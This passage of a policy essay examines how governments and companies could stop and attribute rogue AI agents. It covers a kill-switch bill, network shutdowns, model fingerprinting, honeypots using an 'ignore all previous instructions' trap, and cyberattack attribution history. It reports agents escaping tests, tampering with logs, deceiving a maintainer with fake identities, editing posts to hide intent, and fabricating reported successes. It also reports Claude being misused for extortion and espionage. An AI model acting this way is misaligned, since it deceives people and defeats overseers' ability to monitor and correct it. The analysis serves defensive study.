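
- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
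- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without authorization.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself would not let the Secretary issue an order just because a system might cause a catastrophe. The Secretary could issue one if the system had hidden an action from a monitor, even if it had hurt nobody.

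The order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary could tell the company to suspend one account, user or pattern of use, to cut off all users, or to shut the system down. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the weights and activity records, which investigators would need later. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The maximum fine for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day.

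The government must address the order to someone, so it has to know whose system caused the incident. During the July intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could have established that before July 20. By then Hugging Face had contained its part of the attack, although an order might still have made OpenAI shut down the models sooner. Two of the four kinds of incident also depend on what the developer or operator intended. If a criminal had deliberately sent the agents after Hugging Face, the logs could have looked much the same, but the Secretary might have had a weaker case for calling the incident a loss of control.

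The bill might not have covered the July intrusion, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were still taking its test.

The definition of a covered company is another problem. The company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's research model was never on sale, and GPT-5.6 was only being released in the summer of 2026. If "such technology" means the particular model, neither would make OpenAI a covered company. A court might well read the phrase to cover all of a company's large models, and the Secretary could revise the definition by rule. Still, a bill that responds to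 rogue models should explicitly cover unreleased ones, because developers test their most capable models before they sell them.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, as under deliberation. It would at least set a threshold for government action. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a switch may be hard to build, because a model that expects to be turned off may disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. A legal duty to maintain a switch would not help with a copy on a machine that the company doesn't control.

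### Data centers and national networks

If defenders know that an agent is running somewhere in a data center but can't find the job, they can cut the building's network connections or its power. Cutting the network is milder, because the machines keep their memory and can continue work that doesn't need the internet, while the agent can no longer attack anything outside. Cutting the power stops the agent itself, provided that someone also turns off the backup generators, but it destroys any evidence held only in memory.

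Which data centers are shut down matters a great deal to bystanders. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Shutting down these data centers to stop one agent would disrupt services far from Virginia and would not stop a copy running in another state.

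A government could also try to disconnect its country from the rest of the internet. Networks find one another by announcing which addresses they can reach. Vermeer suggests that the US government might isolate the country by making all American backbone companies withdraw these announcements. The government would not need to know the agent's model or owner. However, copies inside the country might still communicate over smaller networks, and the people trying to remove them would lose their foreign connections.

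### Copies on unknown machines

Vermeer mainly considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. None requires knowing the culprit, but a government would need to be sure of the danger, which in Mejia's terms is act attribution without actor attribution.

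The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces a voltage in wires and other conductors. At its maximum of 50,000 volts per meter, it would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer expects large computing facilities to have significant shielding. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers.

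One explosion produces a field of more than three-quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike. They would have very little time to work out who was responsible, and might retaliate before anyone could persuade them that the target was an AI. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and notes that if defenders can identify specific targets, cutting the power would probably be better.

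Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage but probably wouldn't work either. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it.

| Method | Why it might work | Why the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the backbone companies withdraw their routes | Most of the internet would become unreachable | Many of the companies are outside the United States, and the AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
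| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system | Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have American headquarters, and most name lookups would fail after about a day | The AI can use numerical addresses, which don't need a lookup |
| Disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | The largest 10 to 20 exchange points carry a disproportionate share of traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links |

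The domain name system exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so losing it would probably hurt people more than it would hurt a capable AI. Hospitals, banks and emergency services also depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They wouldn't need to identify the rogue AI, but they would also take computing power from everyone else. The second kind, a hunter, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This should cause less harm, but it requires some technical attribution, because the hunter has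 to distinguish a rogue copy from an authorized copy of the same model.

Either program would need to be able to break into computers and stay there, much like the AI it was fighting. A hunter under tight human control might be too slow or too limited to win, while one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's one advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

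The paper covers only actions that one country could take in a hurry, which excludes some of the better ones. If governments and companies agreed in advance on who would disconnect which facilities, and on what evidence, they could respond region by region to a spreading AI. They would still need to know where the copies were, but they could start with the ones they had already found.

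## Tracing activity to a model, an account and a developer

To stop an agent at its source, defenders have to trace a chain from the attacked machine back to whoever is running the agent. The chain has up to six links, and investigators usually need records from several organizations to follow it.

| Link | Who holds the evidence | How investigators get it | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
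| Network address | The victim | From its own logs | The attacker connects through a proxy, an anonymity network or a bystander's machine |
| Host (the machine at that address) | Its owner or the hosting company | They ask for logs and a copy of the disk | The attacker has wiped the machine or moved on |
| Cloud account | The hosting company | They ask the company or get a court order | The customer gave a false name, or a thief is using the account |
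| Model-provider account | The company that serves the model | They give it times and text to search for | A thief is using the API key, or the attacker runs an open-weight model |
| Model | The provider, or whoever runs the model | From the provider's records, or by testing how the model behaves | A reseller has substituted another model, or nobody outside has seen this one |
| Developer or operator | The companies and people involved | From internal records, testimony or an admission | The operator hides behind a shell company, or several parties share the blame |

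A victim starts tracing from the network address the activity came from, but a model provider can start from an account its monitoring has flagged and trace the activity to the victims. In the Hugging Face case, neither company could see the whole chain, and they connected their parts only by comparing records on July 20.

Investigators can sometimes work around a failed step in the trace. If the host belongs to a bystander, for example, the agent may have left its API key on the disk, and investigators can use the key to identify the model provider.

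### What a model provider can see

An agent that uses a hosted model sends the model its instructions and the results of its commands, so the provider can often reconstruct an attack from its own records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion operation that the company calls GTG-2002. Someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organizations, including government bodies and healthcare providers. Claude broke into networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The operator also gave it a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorized security testing.

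Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and gave technical indicators to its partners. It did not name the operator. Its simulated version of the instruction file includes a request to communicate in Russian, but many people speak Russian, and someone who doesn't could include that request to mislead investigators. Anthropic's response relied on operational attribution, and the bans required even less, because Anthropic only had to know which accounts were involved.

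Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes a campaign called GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Its members chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. The company banned accounts as it found them, without waiting to establish a link to China.

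The published report doesn't explain why Anthropic blamed China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

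The working hours are the weakest of these reasons because timing is easy to fake. This evidence also existed only because people still had to approve Claude's work. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, particularly if no one else had used the same servers, but outsiders could not check it because Anthropic had published no addresses.

### What the critics could not check

Critics objected to the missing evidence on two grounds, the first of which was practical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organizations therefore could not search their logs to find out whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately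 with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. A hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement still had nothing to search for.

The second objection was to the attribution. Mike Bell, who runs a security company, pointed out in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that Anthropic had not described its method and that no government had yet publicly confirmed the conclusion. He was writing within a day of publication and did not argue that the conclusion was wrong. The first objection matters more for most defenders, because they could have used a list of addresses even if they doubted the attribution to China.

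Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Their choice seems less odd now that Anthropic has described a suspected Russian espionage group that also relied on Claude. But Anthropic made both attributions, so the second isn't independent support.

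Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude, not what the hackers did by hand or with another company's model. Its records needed checking too, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A transcript in which an agent reports a successful break-in is therefore a reason to contact the supposed victim, who can check whether it happened.

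### When the account belongs to another victim

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes cases in which tracing activity to an account would have identified the owner of a stolen API key rather than the attacker. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one target and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and related groups. The activist's software switched between keys, so the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

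The report also describes a reseller that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. A customer could therefore tell the police in good faith, but mistakenly, that they had been using Claude.

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable signal, because AI now lets a single activist run a campaign that until recently would have taken a team.

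The company still traced some operations to specific firms or people. It connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account and then to a French advertising agency, partly because the sites shared hosting. In a hacking operation that it places in Changsha, China, it identified two of the operators as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. Those details might help a prosecutor, but they don't establish whether a state agency chose the students' targets. An outside research group supplied the original tip about a third operation, a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and independently confirmed who was involved.

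### Storm-2139: suing first, naming later

Microsoft had to trace the people in a network it calls Storm-2139, which used customers' stolen API keys to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The network bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Users then made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft then knew them only by the websites and tools they used. That was enough for a court to let Microsoft seize a website their network depended on.

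The seizure then produced new evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court papers became public in January, members began speculating in the group's channels about who the defendants were. In one exchange, they discussed the real name of a member called Fiz, who had apparently leaked it on two coding sites. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. People Microsoft suspects were members also emailed the lawyers to blame someone else in the group.

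On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) attributes the identifications to "investigation and discovery" but doesn't explain which record led to which person. It lists many of the links: domains run by American registries, a rented Amazon server at one end of the tunnel into Azure, and code repositories under the members' aliases. Microsoft also identified a person in Illinois but left the name out to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft still knew four of the end users only by alias and three others only by the country where they seemed to live.

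Microsoft responded to an attack before attributing it, contrary to the usual advice, and identified the first culprits about two months after filing suit. Its method relied on frightened people talking, so it might not work against agents, but it could still work against the people who sell them stolen keys.

### Recognizing a model from its behavior

If no provider comes forward, investigators can try to identify the model from its behavior, which is called fingerprinting. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes active fingerprinting, in which the investigator can question the model, from passive fingerprinting, in which the investigator sees only its responses to someone else's questions. LLMmap, an earlier active method, identifies the model's version from its answers to eight questions. A passive method called Trace identifies the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands the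 agent runs on a decoy server.

One-word answers can help identify the model that gave them. A model repeatedly asked to pick a random color, for instance, will choose some colors more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected distributions of one-token answers (a token is a word or a piece of one) from 165 models on the marketplace OpenRouter. These distributions matched a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The study also tested verification, the easier task of checking whether a model is the one its seller claims. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. One endpoint sold under a proprietary brand was indistinguishable from a model in the open-weight Qwen family.

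Longer samples can make identification much more accurate. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier that read whole conversations identified the model's family and size 98% of the time. Recognizing the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, was much harder. The best average accuracy was 91% with two possible prompts, but a classifier choosing among many had trouble exceeding 63%. A distinctive system prompt could point to one operator, whereas the same model may serve millions of people.

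High accuracy on familiar models can also disappear on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on how many tokens a provider counts in a given prompt. The method worked perfectly during development, but on cases set aside for the final test it could make a usable comparison only half the time, and even then it recognized only half of the related pairs. Outputs also vary from one run to the next, which makes fingerprinting from them less reliable than examining a model's parameters, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Investigators of an intrusion seldom have those parameters.

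Identifying a model by its fingerprint also requires an earlier record of that model's behavior. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method called LIDAR that first records how known models behave and then tries to distinguish them from models it has no record of. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so no outsider could have had such a record. At best, a test might have placed it in the same family as OpenAI's public models. A test that could only choose from a list of known models would have picked the most similar one, possibly from another company.

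### Why a flagged source is often the wrong one

Suppose that an attack could have come from any of 200 equally likely sources, and investigators apply a test to each of them. The test flags the true source 95% of the time (its sensitivity) and flags an innocent one 1% of the time (its false-positive rate). On average it will flag 0.95 true sources and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged source is the true one is therefore:

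0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1.99) ≈ 32%

Even if a test wrongly flags only one innocent source in a hundred, two out of three sources it flags are innocent, because so many innocent sources are tested. The resulting list of about three names is very useful for deciding whom to call, but it would be a terrible basis for accusing any one of them.

Investigators can improve the odds in two ways. They can shorten the list first. If hosting records leave only ten candidates, the same result is right about 91% of the time. Or they can add a second test with the same error rates. Both tests will flag the true source 90.25% of the time and an average of 199 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 innocent candidates, which raises the probability that a candidate flagged by both is the source to about 98%. This works only if the tests err independently. Two fingerprints of the same text may well both be wrong because of the same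 quirk, but a fingerprint and a billing record probably won't be.

The verification test in *One Token Is Enough* was designed to check one claimed model. If someone used it to search all 165 models for the culprit, it would flag about 12 wrong models along with the right one, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. These figures assume that the true source is among the 165 models, and if it isn't, every flag is false.

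### Traps and signed identities

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what intruders do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes one designed to detect AI agents by hiding instructions in the text that intruders see, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and answer a question. A quick and sensible reply suggests an AI, because a simple automated program can't understand the question and a person needs time to read it and type an answer.

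The trap can fail if a well-trained agent ignores the hidden instruction, or if an operator who knows about the timing test slows the agent down. Even when the trap works, it shows only that the intruder is an AI, not whose it is. *Say Shibboleth* tries to identify the model with decoy services whose requirements make the agent reveal evidence about it. The services also probe how the agent carries out commands, in order to identify its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Identifying a rare or custom-built harness could narrow the search more than identifying a popular model would.

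Developers could instead make agents identify themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public. A website might receive only a code, which an authorized investigator could later match to a name.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how to trace an agent that signs each action with a cryptographic key or token. When someone discovers unauthorized access, investigators check which token authorized it, follow the delegations back to a master key, and find the person or company behind it. If the agent in the freight case had signed its requests, this would have led to the contractor on the first day, without a court order.

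That condition is the problem, because an agent that breaks into a server doesn't need to sign anything, and a signature made with a stolen key points to the victim of the theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover only specific tasks and can't be passed on by the agent, which would limit theft but not prevent it. As of November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such schemes too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale.

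Signatures may be more useful for controlling access than for tracing. A service could refuse any agent that lacks a valid signature without needing to know who sent it, though some of the refused agents would then pretend to be people.

### Models with no provider

A fingerprint may show that an attacker is running a particular open-weight model, but anyone could have downloaded it. The developer's nationality is also weak evidence of the operator's. In July, for example, Hugging Face itself ran a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack.

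With no provider account to trace, investigators have to rely on the host and the cloud account. Attackers leave billing records if they rent the hardware, but not if they own it. If they run the model on hijacked machines, the victim is billed instead.

Public knowledge of AI attacks is therefore skewed toward attackers who use hosted models. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can produce a similar count for open-weight models, because no company sees everyone who uses them. If Saade is right that a careful state would build its own system, the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in any provider's report.

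### Invented people and altered records

Agents can also open accounts under false names, as one did during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that on July 28 the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It had researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the agent based the fake accounts on real people and used a second account to vouch for the first.

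The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

To an outsider, this would have looked like several strangers with untraceable addresses arguing over a code change. An investigator who trusted the profiles could have wrongly suspected a real person whose details the agent had used. AISI had the transcripts and controlled the machines, so it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorized actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. GitHub could have done that because the account broke its rules, whether or not it knew that an AI was responsible.

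One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. An account's history may therefore mix the work of several agents, even ones that never ran at the same time. Investigators who treat each account as one attacker would miscount the attackers and misjudge their habits.

People can dispute who is responsible even when every record is available. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, but AISI was operating it, had given it internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that describing such an agent as "going rogue"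 risks obscuring the human decisions behind the incident. The agent exceeded what AISI had authorized, but that alone doesn't determine how to divide the blame between AISI and Anthropic.

According to Greenblatt, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the OpenAI incident had tried to tamper with logs. Operators should therefore send logs immediately to a separate system that agents have no permission to write to. Investigators can then compare those logs with the records of the victim, the hosting company and the model provider. If the provider's transcript shows a successful login that is missing from the victim's log, someone may have altered a record, or the agent may have invented its success, as Claude sometimes did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

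## Whether attribution is hard, or mainly slow and political

Tracing an agent through accounts and logs can fail at any step, and specialists disagree about how often it fails in the cases that matter most. Some think a careful attacker can make it impossible to identify who was responsible. Others think governments usually find out, and that the public hears late because officials need time to gather evidence, protect their sources and decide whether to speak. A response that needs a named culprit may never become possible if the first group is right, and may become possible months after the defenders have had to act if the second is.

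### Why the culprit might be unknowable

In March 2018, Vitaly Kamluk, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Kaspersky had just exposed a forged clue in an attack on the Winter Olympics, and Kamluk expected the industry to make many mistakes if such forgeries continued.

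Attackers choose much of what investigators later examine. They can work from a stranger's hijacked computer, write in another language, keep another country's office hours or use somebody else's tools. Grindal and colleagues give the example of EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, reportedly developed and that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used. Some states may also be imitating criminals. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, report suspicions that Chinese state-linked hackers use ransomware partly as a smokescreen. Anthropic has also found that an attack's sophistication is no longer reliable evidence that a state was behind it.

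A long list of solved cases doesn't refute this argument, because most of those cases may involve careless attackers. The list would be missing the attackers with the most skill and the strongest reasons to hide, who may be the ones a government most needs to identify.

### Why it might only take time

Rid and Buchanan argue that investigators reduce uncertainty gradually, so a case is not simply solved or unsolvable. They say that how far an investigation gets depends partly on the effort put into it. That effort depends on the damage, so a government may never look hard at a break-in that seems harmless.

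Investigators also have evidence besides code and logs. An attacker can plant a Korean word in a program, but faking an intercepted phone call between the people who ordered the operation is much harder, especially for an attacker who doesn't know that anyone is listening. Rid and Buchanan therefore expect states with strong intelligence agencies to attribute attacks better than even very capable companies. Some attacks also require resources that few possess. Whoever built Stuxnet had to test it on the type of centrifuge that Iran used, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments.

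In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) write that investigators have attributed a lot of the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom. They treat naming the culprit in public as a separate decision. A government that has identified an attacker can name it publicly, complain to it privately, or tell only its own officials and perhaps some partners. The government has to consider the intelligence it holds, the severity of the incident, its relations with other countries and what it is prepared to do next.

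A government that says nothing may therefore still know who the culprit is. But this also makes the position hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent government knows.

### Olympic Destroyer, a false flag that failed

The attack that alarmed Kamluk is now called Olympic Destroyer. It took place on February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. A worm stole passwords and erased files on networks connected to the Games. It took down the official website, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets, and it stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort.

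Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how researchers drew different connections over the next few days. Cisco Talos noticed similarities to NotPetya, while Intezer saw links to Chinese groups. Recorded Future found similarities to Lazarus, a North Korean group, but declined to name a culprit. Microsoft said it had found a particular exploit in the worm, then retracted the claim.

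Kaspersky's software found a clue that looked decisive. When Microsoft's standard tools build a program, they add a hidden record, called a Rich header, of the tool versions and components used. The header in the worm's file-erasing component was identical to one in a Lazarus program and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

The attackers had copied the header. Kaspersky's analysts, writing on the company's research site Securelist, compared it with the program it was supposed to describe. The header indicated that the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft development tool from 1998, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then and contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts also found another copy of the eraser, apparently built more than an hour and a half after the attack on the resort's hotels began. The attackers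 had removed a 60-minute delay from this copy and had forgotten to fake its header, probably because they were in a hurry.

Other evidence fitted Lazarus badly too. The group normally protected its programs with passwords of at least 30 characters, while the worm used "123", and Kim Jong-un's sister was at the ceremony.

Kaspersky had found the match on February 13 and exposed the forgery in early March, less than a month later. But ruling out Lazarus didn't identify the real culprit. Kaspersky noted that some of the attackers' methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-language group, but could not rule out that someone was framing Sofacy.

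American intelligence officials seem to have had an answer by February 25, when SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) relayed a Washington Post report in which anonymous officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The officials also knew that the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise. The British and American governments did not formally blame the GRU until October 2020. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice accuses two officers of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. If that is right, the comparison Talos made in the first few days pointed toward the real culprit, although the similar commands were public knowledge and proved little by themselves.

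### How long governments have taken

Other cases show a similar gap between identifying a probable culprit and announcing it. The third column below gives an early public sign that somebody had identified one, though analysts may have been confident earlier.

| Attack | Date | Early sign of an answer | Formal naming | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, a film studio | November 24, 2014 | December 17, 2014: anonymous US officials blame North Korea | December 19, 2014: the FBI names North Korea | 25 days |
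| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | Later in May: the security company Symantec links it to Lazarus | December 2017: the US names North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | November 2017: the CIA blames the GRU in a classified assessment, according to the Washington Post | February 2018: Britain and the US name Russia's military | Under 8 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 9, 2018 | February 2018: anonymous US officials blame the GRU | October 19, 2020: Britain and the US name the GRU | 32 months |
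| SolarWinds, whose infected software updates let spies into US agencies | Disclosed December 13, 2020 | January 2021: US agencies call it likely Russian | April 15, 2021: the US names the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service | 4 months |
| Viasat, a satellite internet company | February 24, 2022 | March 2022: anonymous US officials blame the GRU | May 10, 2022: the EU, Britain and the US name Russia | 75 days |
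| Polish energy sites | December 29, 2025 | January 2026: analysts blame Russian groups | July 13, 2026: Britain and the EU name the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service | 196 days |
| A Romanian government body | December 2025 | None public | November 2026: Romania names Turla, a Russia-linked group | About 11 months |

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) provides the best evidence that politics affects the timing of attribution. It lists earlier British accusations, including one in February 2020 that blamed a single GRU unit for power cuts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016 and for an attack on Georgian websites in October 2019. The accusation came about 50, 38 and four months after these events. The first power cut probably didn't take 12 times as long to investigate as the attack on Georgia. British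 officials more likely decided to speak about all three at once, though evidence from the later attacks may have strengthened the earlier cases.

A government can name an attacker quickly when one of its intelligence agencies already has access to the attacker's networks. In January 2015, the New York Times reported that the NSA had started breaking into North Korean networks in 2010, which would explain how the FBI could name North Korea 25 days after the Sony attack. The FBI said it was withholding some of its evidence to protect its sources, and several outside researchers doubted that North Korea was responsible.

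But politics doesn't explain all of the delay. In the NotPetya case, the CIA apparently needed at least four months to reach high confidence, longer than the two governments then took to attribute the attack publicly. The interval for SolarWinds is about 13 months if counted from March 2020, when the intruders began distributing infected updates, but for most of that time nobody knew there was an attack to attribute.

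In the Polish case, investigators agreed on the country long before they agreed on the agency. Paganini (2026), in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid*, reports that ESET, a Slovak security company, blamed Sandworm with medium confidence because the attack resembled the group's earlier ones. Sandworm is the GRU unit that Britain and the US blame for Olympic Destroyer. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* reports that CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, instead blamed a group that the FBI connects to the FSB's Center 16. In February, Rottinger and colleagues still attributed the attack to Sandworm. In July, the UK and EU reached a conclusion that matched CERT Polska's, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

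This disagreement mattered to a government deciding which Russian officials to punish, but the operator of a power plant could largely ignore it, since it had to remove the same malware and secure the same devices in either case. The announcement also came before the technical findings were complete. Almost four weeks later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant, by a route that nobody had observed before.

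An official accusation may not settle the argument either. EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy in Bucharest denied that Moscow controlled the attack and complained that Romania had given no evidence. Russia would probably have denied it even if Romania had published evidence, but outsiders can't judge the accusation without seeing the evidence for it.

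### What the datasets leave out

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, has a *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* that covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which covers attributions since 2022, shows that most come within four months of the start of an incident, although some take 50 months or more.

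Grindal and colleagues studied 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 and found public attributions for 70 of them, or 85%. Private organizations, including security companies and news media, alone attributed 48 incidents, governments alone attributed 15, and both attributed the other seven.

These figures favor the view that attribution is mostly slow, but they are biased toward it. The 82 incidents came from a list of state-sponsored attacks, and an attack is unlikely to get onto such a list unless somebody already suspects a state. EuRepoC uses public sources, so it misses secret attributions and undisclosed attacks. An attack that nobody has attributed also has no interval, so the average leaves it out. If investigators name the culprits in six out of ten attacks within four months and never solve the other four, the average interval will still be under four months.

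Very long intervals also take years to appear in the data. In September 2024, Estonia blamed the GRU for breaking into three ministries in November 2020. An average for 2020 attacks calculated before that announcement would have left out this interval of almost four years.

Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp report in *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* that attribution times for attacks on EU countries have fallen since 2020, partly because more attackers identify themselves. Ransomware groups do it to put pressure on their victims, while politically motivated hackers want publicity and may exaggerate what they have done. These claims quickly provide a name, but often not the country of origin a government needs. Rottinger and colleagues found that 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks they recorded in the EU in 2025 were publicly linked to a named group, but mostly not to a country.

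### Why a government might speak or stay silent

A government may name an attacker to deter further attacks, to establish which conduct it considers unacceptable, or to disrupt the attacker's work. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that public disclosures did not deter the groups but did make them pause their operations.

Naming a state can speed up even defenses that don't require knowing the culprit. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that network administrators patch a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. Administrators don't have time to fix every flaw, and knowing who is exploiting one helps them decide which to fix first.

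Governments stay silent mainly because published evidence can expose its source. Rid and Buchanan still think governments are too secretive, because publishing details makes an accusation more credible and helps others defend themselves. Governments may also want to make accusations jointly, which is difficult to arrange. In 2025, EuRepoC recorded no joint attribution of a specific attack on a target in the EU. But governments don't always wait for a public attribution before responding. Bund and colleagues found that 27.5% of EU countries' political responses weren't preceded by one.

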